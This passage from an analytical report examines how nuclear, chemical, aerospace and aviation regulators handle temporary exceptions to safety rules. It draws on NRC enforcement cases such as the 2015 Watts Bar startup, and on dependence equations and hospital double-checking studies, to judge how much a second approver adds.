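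Older guidance allowed more time. Under NRC's *Administrative Letter 95-05, Revision 2* (1999), a regional office could issue a notice for up to 14 days if the problem would not recur and the plant would soon be back in compliance. Headquarters handled cases that needed a licence amendment. The plant had to apply for the amendment within 48 hours of its oral request, and NRC staff were normally expected to issue it within four weeks of the notice. The regional office and headquarters each needed the other's agreement before acting.

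Today a plant that asks orally must send a written request within two working days, even if the NRC refused. The agency replies in writing within another two working days. Its letter names the key staff who took part, states which criteria the plant did or did not meet, and records whether the written request matches what the company said by telephone. The NRC publishes the letter, so anyone can find out who agreed to the departure and why, which is not true of a temporary change filed at a plant.

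If new information undermines the case for the notice, the NRC must end it early. The plant then has six hours to tell the agency how it proposes to return to compliance. The NRC can extend a notice that covers the time needed to review an amendment, but only before the notice expires and with written reasons. If the notice expires before the NRC issues the amendment, the plant must comply with the original condition.

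After the NRC issues a notice, the resident inspector starts a follow-up inspection. If poor maintenance caused the generator to fail, the NRC will normally take enforcement action over the maintenance, even though it issued the notice. The NRC also expects the plant's owner to consider whether the licence needs a permanent amendment. If the owner decides against one and the same generator fails again, the owner may find it harder to argue that the situation was unavoidable.

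When severe weather threatens the electricity supply, keeping a reactor running may protect people who need heat or hospital care. Another outside body, either a government agency or an independent organisation such as a regional power authority, must first determine that there is an emergency. The plant gives the NRC the name and telephone number of the official who made the determination so that staff can verify it. The NRC then weighs the harm from losing the plant's power against the radiological and other hazards of continuing to run it. The plant's written request is due within three hours.

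### Chemical plants

American chemical plants that handle highly hazardous substances must follow a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. The rule, *§ 1910.119 Process safety management* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), covers management of change in paragraph (l), which requires employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning a like-for-like substitution.

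Replacing a broken valve with an identical one would thus need no review under this paragraph, but sending the liquid through a different line would. Before making the change, the employer has to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time period needed and the authorisation required.

OSHA is stricter about timing than the nuclear rule for temporary changes, because it has no shorter process that postpones the full review. A pipe installed for a weekend needs a technical basis beforehand, just as a permanent one does. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England supports this approach, since the pipe that failed was a temporary bypass.

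The rule is less demanding in other respects, as it does not specify how many people must authorise a change, what rank they must hold or whether any of them must be independent of production. The employer decides these points in its own procedures. One company might require a process engineer and a safety manager to sign, while another accepts the signature of the production supervisor who asked for the change. Both would have addressed the authorisation requirements.

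The employer must also decide how long a temporary change may remain, but paragraph (l) sets no maximum. This flexibility makes sense for an industry whose processes vary so much, but it means a supervisor can choose a generous period at the outset and never need an extension. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* can't impose a maximum, because they neither add to nor reduce the legal requirements.

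### Spacecraft and aircraft

NASA, the American space agency, deals with production pressure by involving a technical authority from outside the project's chain of command when a project requests a waiver from a technical requirement. A project manager worried about a launch date can argue with that person but can't order them to agree. The management member who signs a temporary change at a nuclear plant may have no such protection. However, an independent engineer may still depend on the project's staff for data, and can be misled by the same mistaken test result.

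Airlines decide many exceptions in advance. A minimum equipment list identifies items that may be out of order when an aircraft flies, and the conditions that then apply. If a listed item fails shortly before departure, the crew does not have to work out from scratch whether the flight would be safe, because somebody has already made that judgement without the pressure of waiting passengers.

Nuclear technical specifications do something similar by allowing a fixed time for repairs. The licence permits the three-day departure for the generator in advance, and the plant needs to call the NRC only when the three days run out. Advance decisions work well for foreseeable failures, but they would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where nobody had thought of the need to isolate the accumulators.

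The table compares the three nuclear routes with the chemical-plant rule.

| Regime | What may be waived or changed | Who approves | Is an approver independent of production? | Time limit | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary procedure change at a nuclear plant | Steps in a procedure, if its intent stays the same | Two members of plant management, at least one a senior reactor operator | Not necessarily | Varies by plant; 45 to 60 days on the 1982 form | Plant review and approval within 14 days |
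| Emergency departure under 10 CFR 50.54(x) | A licence condition or technical specification | At least one senior reactor operator, or someone above them in the chain of command | Not required | No fixed period; depends on the emergency | Notice to the NRC within one hour; written report within 60 days |
| Notice of enforcement discretion | Enforcement of a licence condition or technical specification | NRC regional head or delegate, with headquarters' agreement | Yes | Rarely more than five days | Written request and NRC letter, each within two working days; follow-up inspection |
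| Management of change under OSHA's rule | Chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities in a hazardous process | Whoever the employer's procedures specify | Not required | Set by the employer for each temporary change | No separate deadline; the review comes before the change |

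## How the control fails: documented cases

Most of the public evidence on failed approvals at American nuclear plants comes from notices the NRC issues when its inspectors find a violation, and from reports plant owners file about their own mistakes. These documents describe particular failures well, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many temporary changes the same plants handled correctly and nobody knows how many improper ones went unnoticed. Three violations in a year would be much more alarming at a plant that makes thirty changes than at one that makes three thousand.

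Approval also failed in different ways. Sometimes staff asked nobody, sometimes they used a route meant for trivial corrections, and sometimes several people agreed to go ahead although none of them knew whether the plan would work. A second approver would have helped in some of these cases but hardly at all in others.

### Changes that nobody approved

On 11 October 1989, staff at the Duane Arnold plant departed from the written procedure during a surveillance test, a periodic check that safety equipment works. The change required agreement from two members of plant management beforehand and prompt review by the plant's operations committee afterwards, but it received neither. The NRC treated the omission as a Severity Level IV violation, on a scale where Level I is the most serious. The agency's library entry for the inspection, *Forwards Safety Insp Rept 50-331/89-22 on 890909-1023 & notice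 of violation* (1989), calls the fault an "improper method" of modifying surveillance procedures.

The manager of the owner's nuclear division replied in December with *Response to Notice of Violation Transmitted with Inspection Report 89022* (Mineck, 1989). He wrote that the test procedure had contained inconsistent flow requirements for the standby gas treatment system, which filters air from the building around the reactor before releasing it. He did not say which steps staff had altered or why, but the inconsistency is a plausible reason, because someone who finds two flow figures in one procedure has to choose between them.

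The owner's revision removed the inconsistencies. Two managers and the committee reviewed it, and it took effect on 10 November. Plant management also told staff in writing to follow procedures strictly and explained what they must do to change one. The inspectors were also concerned about testing the building for leaks in windy weather. According to Mineck, later tests in calm conditions gave similar satisfactory results, so there is no sign that the October test missed a leak.

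A second approver would probably have helped, because the two managers would have had to look at the flow requirements before the test and could have settled the conflict then. Skipping their approval also prevented the committee's follow-up review, since the committee could review only the changes it knew about. The omission went unnoticed until an NRC inspection found it.

At the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, the plant's own review committee found a similar omission during a routine review of procedures. According to a *Licensee Event Report* from early 1982, staff had started using a procedure without asking the committee or the plant's general manager to approve it. The procedure was for sampling reactor coolant while the normal sampling system was unavailable. Both had to approve it before use because it was a new procedure, not a temporary change to an old one. They did so within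 24 hours of the committee's discovery.

The new procedure was similar to others the plant had already approved, with some added guidance. The owner reported no effect on public health or safety. Judging from the report, approvers would have found nothing to correct, but the plant learned this only after staff had begun using the procedure.

The correction at Brunswick was modest. The report attributed the event to the responsible managers' failure to follow existing instructions. Those managers discussed the event and were to read the report. That correction relies on the same people remembering the instructions next time. A plant could instead bar its document clerks from issuing any procedure that lacks the number of the committee meeting that approved it.

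### A small change of wording at Watts Bar

In November 2015 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, was restarting Unit 1 of its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee after a maintenance outage. One step in the startup instructions required operators to "raise" the reactor coolant system to between 135 and 160°F. On 9 November the manager in charge of shift operations had the step changed to "initiate" a heat-up to that range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* gives both wordings.

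The old wording required the crew to wait until the coolant was hot enough before starting the next task, drawing a bubble in the pressurizer. The new wording let them start it as soon as they had turned on the heat. The pressurizer is a tank connected to the coolant system, and the bubble is a pocket of steam above its water that operators use to control the system's pressure. The NRC concluded that the change altered the instructions' technical intent and the sequence of steps.

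The manager used TVA's process for minor and editorial changes, which required no review by the plant's operations review committee and none under 10 CFR 50.59, the federal test for whether a change needs the NRC's approval. This makes sense for spelling corrections, which would otherwise waste the committee's time. TVA's own rule barred using the process for anything that changed a procedure's intent, technical content or order of steps. But whoever decided whether a change was minor also decided how much review it would get.

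In this case the same manager ordered the change, acted as its "independent qualified reviewer" and gave final approval. A procedure writer typed the new wording on the manager's instruction. Two people handled the change, but only the manager reviewed and approved it, so the review was not independent. The writer could presumably have objected, but only by telling the manager that the manager's own request broke the rules.

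A separate reviewer with operating experience would probably have caught the fault. The edit was short, and the reviewer would only have had to ask whether the coolant still had to reach 135°F before the crew moved on. But a reviewer who receives a document marked "editorial" may check only the grammar. To be much use, the reviewer would have to compare the two versions and classify the change without relying on the label.

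### Misclassified changes at Duane Arnold

Staff at Duane Arnold also had trouble with classification. In 1989 they used the plant's document change forms for two temporary changes to a surveillance procedure. NRC inspectors found that they had not adequately reviewed whether the changes needed a safety evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. A second signature on those forms would have helped only if the signer knew what the plant's safety analysis report said about the equipment.

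The same findings included a change to a steam-leak detection system. Staff had lengthened its time delay from 1 second to about 3 seconds without going through the plant's design-change process, so nobody prepared a safety evaluation. A longer delay can prevent false alarms, but it also slows the response to a real leak. The two extra seconds may be harmless, but the design-change process would have required someone to check.

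Staff at the plant had also been leaving test equipment connected to safety systems for long periods without adequately evaluating its effect on them. According to NRC's *Report No. 50-331/90009(DRP)* (1990), the plant wrote a rule in response that any test equipment installed for more than 24 hours, or left unattended for more than one hour, must be reviewed as a temporary modification.

A time limit like this leaves less to judgement. At Watts Bar, a manager could call a change editorial based on their own reading of the step, whereas a technician can't plausibly argue that equipment connected for several days has been there for less than one. But under a time limit, some harmless equipment goes through the process while a dangerous device connected for 20 minutes does not. A time limit also couldn't have settled whether the Watts Bar edit was minor, because that depended on what the edit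 meant.

### The penalty at Watts Bar and its withdrawal

The NRC learned of possible violations at Watts Bar in late November 2015. It opened a formal investigation in August 2016 and finished it in May 2019. At a conference with the agency in July 2020, TVA accepted that the change of wording had violated requirements. The NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* records TVA's argument that the change had little safety significance and that nobody had acted deliberately.

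The NRC disagreed at first, and in November 2020 it proposed penalties of $903,471 for five violations, including $300,000 for the change of wording. The covering letter, NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), explains that the agency doubled the $150,000 base penalty for a Severity Level III violation because it considered the manager's actions wilful and because TVA had neither found the violation itself nor taken broad enough action to deal with wilful conduct.

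TVA's lawyers replied in December, denying that the change had been wilful and asking the agency to lower the violation's severity and reduce or withdraw the penalty. NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (July 2021) maintained that the violation had occurred as stated but accepted that it was not wilful. The agency withdrew the $300,000 penalty and rated the violation as having very low safety significance.

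The table shows what happened to all five violations. The other four arose from the startup on 11 November and the investigation that followed.

| Violation | NRC's proposal, November 2020 | Outcome, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the startup step through the editorial process | Severity Level III, $300,000 | Not wilful; very low safety significance; penalty withdrawn |
| Continuing the startup in the face of uncertainty | Severity Level III, no penalty | Unchanged |
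| Operating a cooling system out of sequence | Severity Level III jointly with the missing log entries, $300,000 for both | Not wilful; very low safety significance; penalty withdrawn |
| Failing to record the event in the log | Severity Level III jointly with the violation above | Severity Level III, not wilful, no penalty |
| Giving investigators inaccurate information | Severity Level II, $303,471 | Unchanged |

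NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* shows that the remaining penalty concerned honesty with investigators, not procedure changes. The NRC changed its view of the manager's state of mind and its rating of the safety significance. Its view of the process did not change, so the withdrawal was not a finding that the manager had used the right process.

These reversals also make severity ratings a poor basis for statistics. In April 2016 the NRC recorded the cooling-system violation as a "non-cited violation", a category for less serious findings that do not lead to a formal notice. It raised the rating in 2020 and returned it to the lower category in 2021. A count of serious violations would therefore have included this event only between the 2020 and 2021 changes.

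### The startup on 11 November

Control room staff at Watts Bar made a more dangerous decision two days after the wording changed. The NRC cited the two separately and did not attribute the decision to the new wording.

Water expands as it heats, so operators warming a reactor's coolant have to remove some of it. They normally use a line called letdown, but a valve on that line was under repair. The crew could remove water through the residual heat removal system, which cools a reactor when it is shut down, and through a smaller backup line called excess letdown. To continue the startup, they would have to take the residual heat removal system out of service and rely on excess letdown alone.

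The outage control centre, the team that coordinates work and the schedule during a shutdown, wanted to continue. Site managers knew about the plan. The shift manager agreed and directed the operators to go ahead. Nobody had confirmed that excess letdown could remove water fast enough, and the crew had no approved procedure for an uncontrolled rise if it could not.

The pressurizer's water level then rose from about 45 per cent to 79 per cent in an hour and twenty minutes. To stop the rise, the operators opened two valves and restored letdown through the residual heat removal system. The procedure required them to start the system's pump first, but they did not. The NRC found that the violations had no actual consequences but thought they could have been significant in other circumstances.

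The startup instructions contained two checks that should have stopped the crew earlier. The repair was under a clearance, a document that controls equipment during maintenance, which restricted the reactor to cold shutdown or refuelling. Somebody marked one step "N/A" without explaining why or getting independent verification. The shift manager then initialled another step to confirm that no restrictions remained on moving to the next stage. The NRC attributed this to personnel error. An independent verifier who compared the skipped step with the open clearance would probably have caught the error.

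The decision to rely on the backup line is different because the problem was partly a lack of knowledge. The NRC concluded that neither the outage control centre nor the operators had the knowledge, training or procedural guidance to be certain that the startup would work. Requiring a signature from each group would have made the form look complete without making the plan safer. The crew needed someone who could compare the backup line's capacity with the rate at which the water would expand.

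Pressure mattered at least as much. Operators told the shift manager that excess letdown would not work and that going ahead was not a good idea. In December 2015 he told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns and that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. But in emails and later interviews, he said that others had talked him into going ahead and that senior management had really made the decision. He had no idea whether excess letdown would work, and suspected that it would not.

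Many operators at Watts Bar also told investigators that senior site managers expected them to prove an operation was unsafe or prohibited before they could stop or delay it, so being unsure was not enough. An approval rule normally puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to proceed, and an approver who is unsure can decline to sign.

One more approver from the same management probably would not have helped. The control room staff had already raised the right objection, and the shift manager privately agreed, but they lacked the standing to get it acted on. A rule requiring an operator's consent might have given them that standing on paper, but an operator might have signed anyway. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to TVA about a "chilled work environment" at the plant, in which operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

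TVA's procedures told staff to stop when unsure and not to let production override safety. TVA argued that these were general guidelines the NRC could not enforce, and that enforcing them would be a "sea change" in the agency's practice. The NRC considered the argument and cited the violation anyway. TVA had a reasonable point that such instructions are subjective, even if the agency was right about this startup. An inspector can check a form for a required signature, but to show that a crew failed to stop when unsure, the NRC had to establish what the crew knew and doubted at the time, which took years of interviews.

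The operators made this harder by not logging the loss of control over the water level or their actions to regain it, and the shift's managers did not correct the omission. TVA did not begin a formal evaluation of the causes until 5 January 2016, nearly eight weeks after the startup. If a temporary change had been made on the proper form, a review committee could have examined it much sooner.

TVA later taught the event as a case study to licensed operators, outage staff and senior managers. In January 2016 the site vice president and other leaders questioned every shift manager in person about conservative decisions, the authority to stop and the correct use of "N/A". TVA also revised its procedures to deal with restrictions in clearances. However, the NRC held the site vice president and plant manager of late 2015 directly responsible for the plant's weak decision-making. It issued violations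 to two managers and a plant operator as well as to TVA (NRC, 2020).

### Work that continued without a usable procedure

In 1994, staff at the Surry plant in Virginia discovered that they could not follow the work instructions in a design change. On two occasions they carried on when they should have stopped and revised the instructions through a procedure change. The NRC was concerned because staff already knew the instructions were unworkable, according to its library entry for the inspection, *Forwards insp repts 50-280/94-28* (1994). The entry does not describe the work, its result or the correction.

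No approver could have caught this, because the staff at Surry never submitted a change, although a temporary-change process is meant for such situations. People may skip a process because it is slow, because they think the fix is obvious, or because carrying on caused no trouble on an earlier job. If a plant responds by requiring more signatures, the next crew could be even less willing to stop and ask for approval.

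Watts Bar had a similar violation three weeks before the startup described above. On 21 October 2015, operators used a standby main feedwater pump to keep the water in the steam generators at the right level, although the startup instructions called for the auxiliary feedwater pumps. They did this to help with tests and inspections of some valves. TVA accepted the violation, and the NRC did not consider it wilful. The operators' reason may have been good, but they should have had the instructions changed first.

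In May 1990, staff at Duane Arnold ran a test without a written procedure, so there was no procedure change to approve. They used a pump to raise the pressure in some shutdown cooling pipes to see whether certain valves leaked. The pipes had no pressure gauge, and the test had disabled the high-pressure alarm. Because staff had written neither a test procedure nor a troubleshooting form, the next shift had no agreed pressure limit to read and no named person to call.

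The shift changed while the test was still running. The incoming operators worried that they couldn't tell the pressure, so they had a gauge installed. It read 163 pounds per square inch, above the 150 they took to be the limit. They stopped the test and reported the problem. A later review found that the pipes had a design rating of 175 and that their weakest part could take much more than 150 at the temperatures involved, so the test had done no harm.

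The inspector found that the plant's procedure for special tests did not require staff to use it for this test, although its definition of a special test was vague. The engineer who ran the test agreed that a troubleshooting form would have been appropriate. The two-person approval rule covered changes to procedures, and this test had no procedure, so the crew had not bypassed the rule.

A second approver would probably have asked how the crew would know the pressure, as the incoming operators did. Those operators had neither planned nor set up the test, which may be why the missing gauge bothered them. This is only one case, but it fits the general advice to separate the person who checks from the person who acts.

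### An old number in a permanent procedure

The mistakes described so far involved work done at short notice, but staff at Duane Arnold also followed a permanent procedure for years after one of its numbers had gone out of date. The plant's reactor had automatic power limits that rose with the flow of water through the recirculation system. Exceeding one limit blocked further withdrawal of the control rods, and exceeding another shut the reactor down.

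The instruments measured the flow as a percentage of its rated value. A calibration procedure written in 1974 set 100 per cent at 26,550 gallons a minute, based on data from the plant's first startup. The ratio between the pumped flow and the total flow through the core later changed, so the plant had to pump more water to get the same total flow. By 1990 the correct figure was 28,800 gallons a minute. Because staff were still calibrating to the 1974 figure, the instruments overstated the flow and the limits allowed too much power. With the reactor at 83 per cent power, the instruments showed a flow of 91.5 per cent when it was actually about 83.5 per cent.

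An operator in training noticed the mismatch in February 1990. The responsible engineer heard about it in March, and on 25 May plant staff concluded that the limits were set too high. Engineers revised the calibration procedure, and staff recalibrated the instruments on 26 June.

Duane Arnold was supposed to review its procedures every two years under ANSI N18.7-1976, the industry standard on administrative controls. But the plant counted a successful run of a surveillance procedure as a review of it, and inspectors found several procedures that had been reviewed only in this way. A successful run does little to show that the numbers in a procedure are right, since staff can calibrate an instrument perfectly to the wrong value. The inspectors also noted that the plant had lost about half of its system engineers in six months without a similar cut in the workload.

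Two-person approval of temporary changes does not apply to a mistake like this, which was in a permanent procedure. The committee would have reviewed a temporary change with a wrong flow figure soon after staff made it. The permanent procedure had no expiry date, and a review every two years is little protection if nobody has to read the document. An organisation that concentrates on exceptions can easily overlook its everyday rules.

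### Which faults a second approver would have caught

The table classifies the cases by where the main fault lay. The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, when faults look easier to spot, and it assumes a qualified second approver who is separate from the person requesting the change.

| Case | Main fault | Would a second approver probably have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance test at Duane Arnold, October 1989 | No approval | Yes, if the conflicting flow requirements prompted the change |
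| Sampling procedure at Brunswick, 1982 | No approval | No fault in the procedure came to light |
| New wording at Watts Bar, 9 November 2015 | Wrong process, with one person as requester, reviewer and approver | Yes |
| Temporary changes at Duane Arnold, 1989 | Poor screening for a safety evaluation | Only with good knowledge of the safety report |
| Step marked "N/A" at Watts Bar, November 2015 | No independent verification | Yes |
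| Startup on excess letdown at Watts Bar, 11 November 2015 | Lack of knowledge and pressure to proceed | Probably not |
| Unworkable instructions at Surry, 1994 | Nobody requested a change | Only if staff had stopped and asked |
| Leak test at Duane Arnold, 1990 | No written procedure | Yes, if the plant had required approval for the test |
| Flow figure at Duane Arnold, 1974 to 1990 | Outdated number in a permanent procedure | Outside the control |

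In the cases marked "yes", the approver could have found the fault by reading the right document or asking a basic question about the plan. This would have required time to read, some operating knowledge and a reason to take the task seriously, but no unusual expertise.

The excess-letdown startup is the hardest case for anyone who wants to rely on a second signature, because the decision already involved the shift manager, the outage control centre and, at least in the background, site management. The plant needed someone who understood the system, was not responsible for the schedule and could stop the work without first proving that it was dangerous. An approver with only the technical knowledge might have been correct but overruled, as the operators were.

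The Watts Bar edit shows why it helps to check roles as well as signatures. A form with spaces for a reviewer and an approver would have had both filled, and an auditor who only counted signatures might have been satisfied. To find the fault, someone has to compare the names with each other and with the name of the person who requested the change.

Enforcement records leave out the unsafe changes that the control stops, so in that respect they make it look worse than it is. If a second approver refuses to sign a change because it would skip a necessary step, no violation occurs and the NRC has nothing to publish. The plant's files may not even contain a form for the refused change.

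## How much a second reviewer adds

Evidence on how often a second approver prevents a mistake has to come from outside the enforcement records. Reliability engineers have estimated the benefit with equations, and hospital researchers have measured it by watching nurses check each other's work. Neither group was studying exceptions to safety rules, but their results suggest that a second reviewer usually adds much less than simple arithmetic implies, and sometimes adds nothing.

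### The dependence equations

In the formula *p* × *q*, *p* is the first reviewer's miss rate and *q* is the second reviewer's miss rate on flaws the first has missed. An organisation could estimate *p* by testing people one at a time, but it could not estimate *q* that way, because two people who each miss one flaw in ten may miss the same flaws or different ones.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave analysts a way to estimate *q* in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC. They treated dependence as a continuum and picked five points on it. At each point, an equation converts *N*, the chance that the second person would fail when working alone, into *q*. The table applies the equations to two reviewers who would each miss one flaw in ten when working alone.

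| Dependence | Equation for *q* | *q* when *N* = 0.1 | Chance that both miss the flaw | Gain over one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 times |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | about 0.015 | 6.9 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 4.4 times |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 1.8 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | None |

One way to read the equation for high dependence is that the second reviewer copies the first one's mistake half the time and judges independently the other half. At moderate dependence, the second reviewer copies one mistake in seven, and at low dependence, one in twenty.

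The copied share limits the gain however good the reviewers are. If better training cut *N* to 0.01, an independent pair would have one-hundredth of a single reviewer's miss rate, but a highly dependent pair would still have more than half of it. Separating the reviewers can therefore help as much as training them. For a highly dependent pair with *N* = 0.1, halving both reviewers' error rates would reduce the joint miss rate from 0.055 to about 0.026, while moving the same two people to moderate dependence would reduce it to 0.023.

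The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, and the numbers 20, 7 and 2 in the equations were chosen to mark three convenient points on the continuum. None of them was measured in an experiment. Swain and Guttmann drew their human-error data from plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory tasks, but also from expert opinion. They thought the resulting probabilities were good enough to compare arrangements within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants". The equations can support a claim that separating two approvers is worth the trouble, but they can't establish that a particular pair will let through 55 flaws in a thousand.

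Choosing the level of dependence also takes judgement. Two analysts could reasonably rate the same pair of shift supervisors differently, one choosing moderate dependence and the other high, and their estimates of the joint miss rate would then differ by a factor of more than two. Most of the handbook deals with tasks such as reading displays, operating valves and following procedures, so applying its equations to decisions about waiving a rule stretches them further.

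The final version, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, was also meant to help readers recognise and improve equipment, policies and written procedures that make errors likely. This second purpose may be more useful here, because a plant can make such improvements without knowing the exact value of *q*.

Dependence is still part of official practice. The NRC's guidance for SPAR-H, a later method, has analysts adjust an error probability for working conditions, then account for dependence separately. The NRC has since developed a model, published in 2021, that uses behavioural and cognitive science to examine how one person's failure changes the situation for the next. In the tank example, the first approver might wrongly accept the parallel line and write "equivalent flow path" on the form. The second approver then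 reads a false statement that the first approver added. This explanation is more useful than a fraction to someone designing an approval form, because it identifies the sentence that misled the second approver.

### Checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, perhaps by asking the second to "check this 5 ml of paracetamol". The second nurse then looks for 5 ml and may not notice that the prescription was for 3 ml.

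*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies published up to October 2018 that measured either the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. Ten were observational and three were randomised trials, two in hospitals and one in a simulator. Only three of the 13 studies were of good quality, and one of those measured only how often nurses double-checked.

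The other two good studies had different results. Härkänen and colleagues (2015) observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower when nurses double-checked. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulated case and gave it to 43 pairs of nurses. Of the pairs assigned to single checks, 91 per cent missed a wrong dose, compared with 67 per cent of those assigned to double checks. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. The groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which the double-checking group had.

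Kruse and colleagues (1992) ran by far the largest trial, which covered 129,234 doses on wards for older patients. Nurses made about 2.1 errors per thousand doses with double-checking and 3.0 without it. However, the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and errors became less frequent on all the wards as the trial went on.

Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. No study had measured its effect on harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. ISMP agreed that high-quality studies were lacking but continued to recommend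 independent checks for selected medicines. That position is consistent with the review, since weak evidence for a practice doesn't show that it fails. But the lack of good studies also means that hospitals had required double-checking for decades without knowing how well it worked.

### What nurses did when the rule required independence

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had trained observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

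The hospital's written policy told nurses not to share details of a medicine before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of the two roles. But nurses independently checked only 36 (1 per cent) of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check. They gave 92.5 per cent a primed check, which an audit of signatures would have counted as compliant, and the remaining 6.5 per cent had an incomplete check or none.

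For these doses, double-checking made no detectable difference. The observers' notes showed 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The count included many minor departures from hospital policy, and one dose could involve several errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Independent checks were too rare for the researchers to tell whether they worked.

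The results were better where the hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check a dose. They checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those than for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, which Westbrook and colleagues thought might reflect uncertainty. A compulsory check may feel like a formality, but a nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd gives a colleague a real question to answer. However, the doses nurses chose to check may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

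Double-checking was also expensive. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

### A trial of independent checks

Researchers have since tested independent checks directly. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations with errors planted among the medicines. Each pair used both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3 per cent of the errors when one person checked and 77.7 per cent when two checked independently.

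These figures allow a rough test of the dependence equations. A single nurse missed 33.7 per cent of errors, so two nurses whose mistakes were unrelated would have missed about 11 per cent. Pairs actually missed 22.3 per cent, and the equation for high dependence gives 22.5 per cent. The match is this close partly by luck, because the trial's percentages are uncertain by several points. But under moderate dependence, pairs would have caught about 85 per cent of errors, which is above the trial's upper estimate of 82 per cent for double-checks. Even though the nurses followed a procedure for independent checking, they caught about as many errors as the equations predict for a highly dependent pair.

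The results differ greatly by experience, which the average does not show. In the table, the implied *q* is the proportion missed by two nurses divided by the proportion missed by one.

| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by two nurses | Implied *q* | Closest level of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 0.66 | High |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 0.48 | Moderate |
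| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 1.2 | Outside the scale |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last row shows that the calculation fails. It assumes each nurse is equally careful alone and in a pair. The researchers found that this was false, particularly for early-career nurses, whose error detection was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a double-check. Psychologists call this drop in individual effort when people work together social loafing. There was no sign that pairing early-career nurses helped. It appeared to do harm, but that result was not statistically significant and may not be real.

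When working alone, early-career nurses caught 73 per cent of the errors and experienced nurses caught 63 per cent, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. But experienced nurses added more to a colleague's check than early-career nurses did.

Urgency can make a double-check fail completely. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019) reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and accepted it.

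### How far this applies to exceptions

The hospital percentages should not be used to predict how well two people will approve exceptions. A medicine check normally has a right answer, written in the prescription, whereas approving an exception takes judgement, as with the parallel water line. In this respect, exceptions may be harder to review than medicines.

Other differences should make a second reviewer more useful for exceptions than for drug doses. The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and a check that nurses repeat so often easily becomes automatic. An approver who sees two exceptions a month has more reason to stop and read. Many exceptions can also wait an hour, which gives the second approver time to study the request alone. Besides detecting errors, an approver can shorten the exception, add a condition or ask for a different plan, and the nursing studies didn't measure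 the effect of such changes.

The nursing studies also provide little evidence about resisting pressure, because a nurse who spots the wrong dose usually has a colleague who is glad to hear it. In a case like the Watts Bar startup, where operators had already spotted the problem, the kind of independence from the schedule that NASA seeks might matter more than better error detection.

The finding that probably applies most widely is that only 1 per cent of the double checks at the Sydney hospital were independent. The hospital had defined independence, explained it and drawn a flow chart, but busy staff still told each other the answer.

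*Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026) lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff skip or weaken the check. Even a documented check may not have been independent, according to the review. An organisation that wants independent approvals probably needs a system that enforces them, for example by hiding the first approver's decision until the second has recorded their own.

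### When a second person makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. An extra guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may watch less carefully when they know others are watching too. Managers who believe they have plenty of protection may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

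Two-person approval carries the danger of diffused responsibility. The first approver may sign a doubtful change because someone else will look at it, and the second may sign because the first knows the system better and has already agreed. Both act in good faith without either really making the decision. The person asking for the exception may also be less careful, reasonably assuming that two people will catch anything serious.

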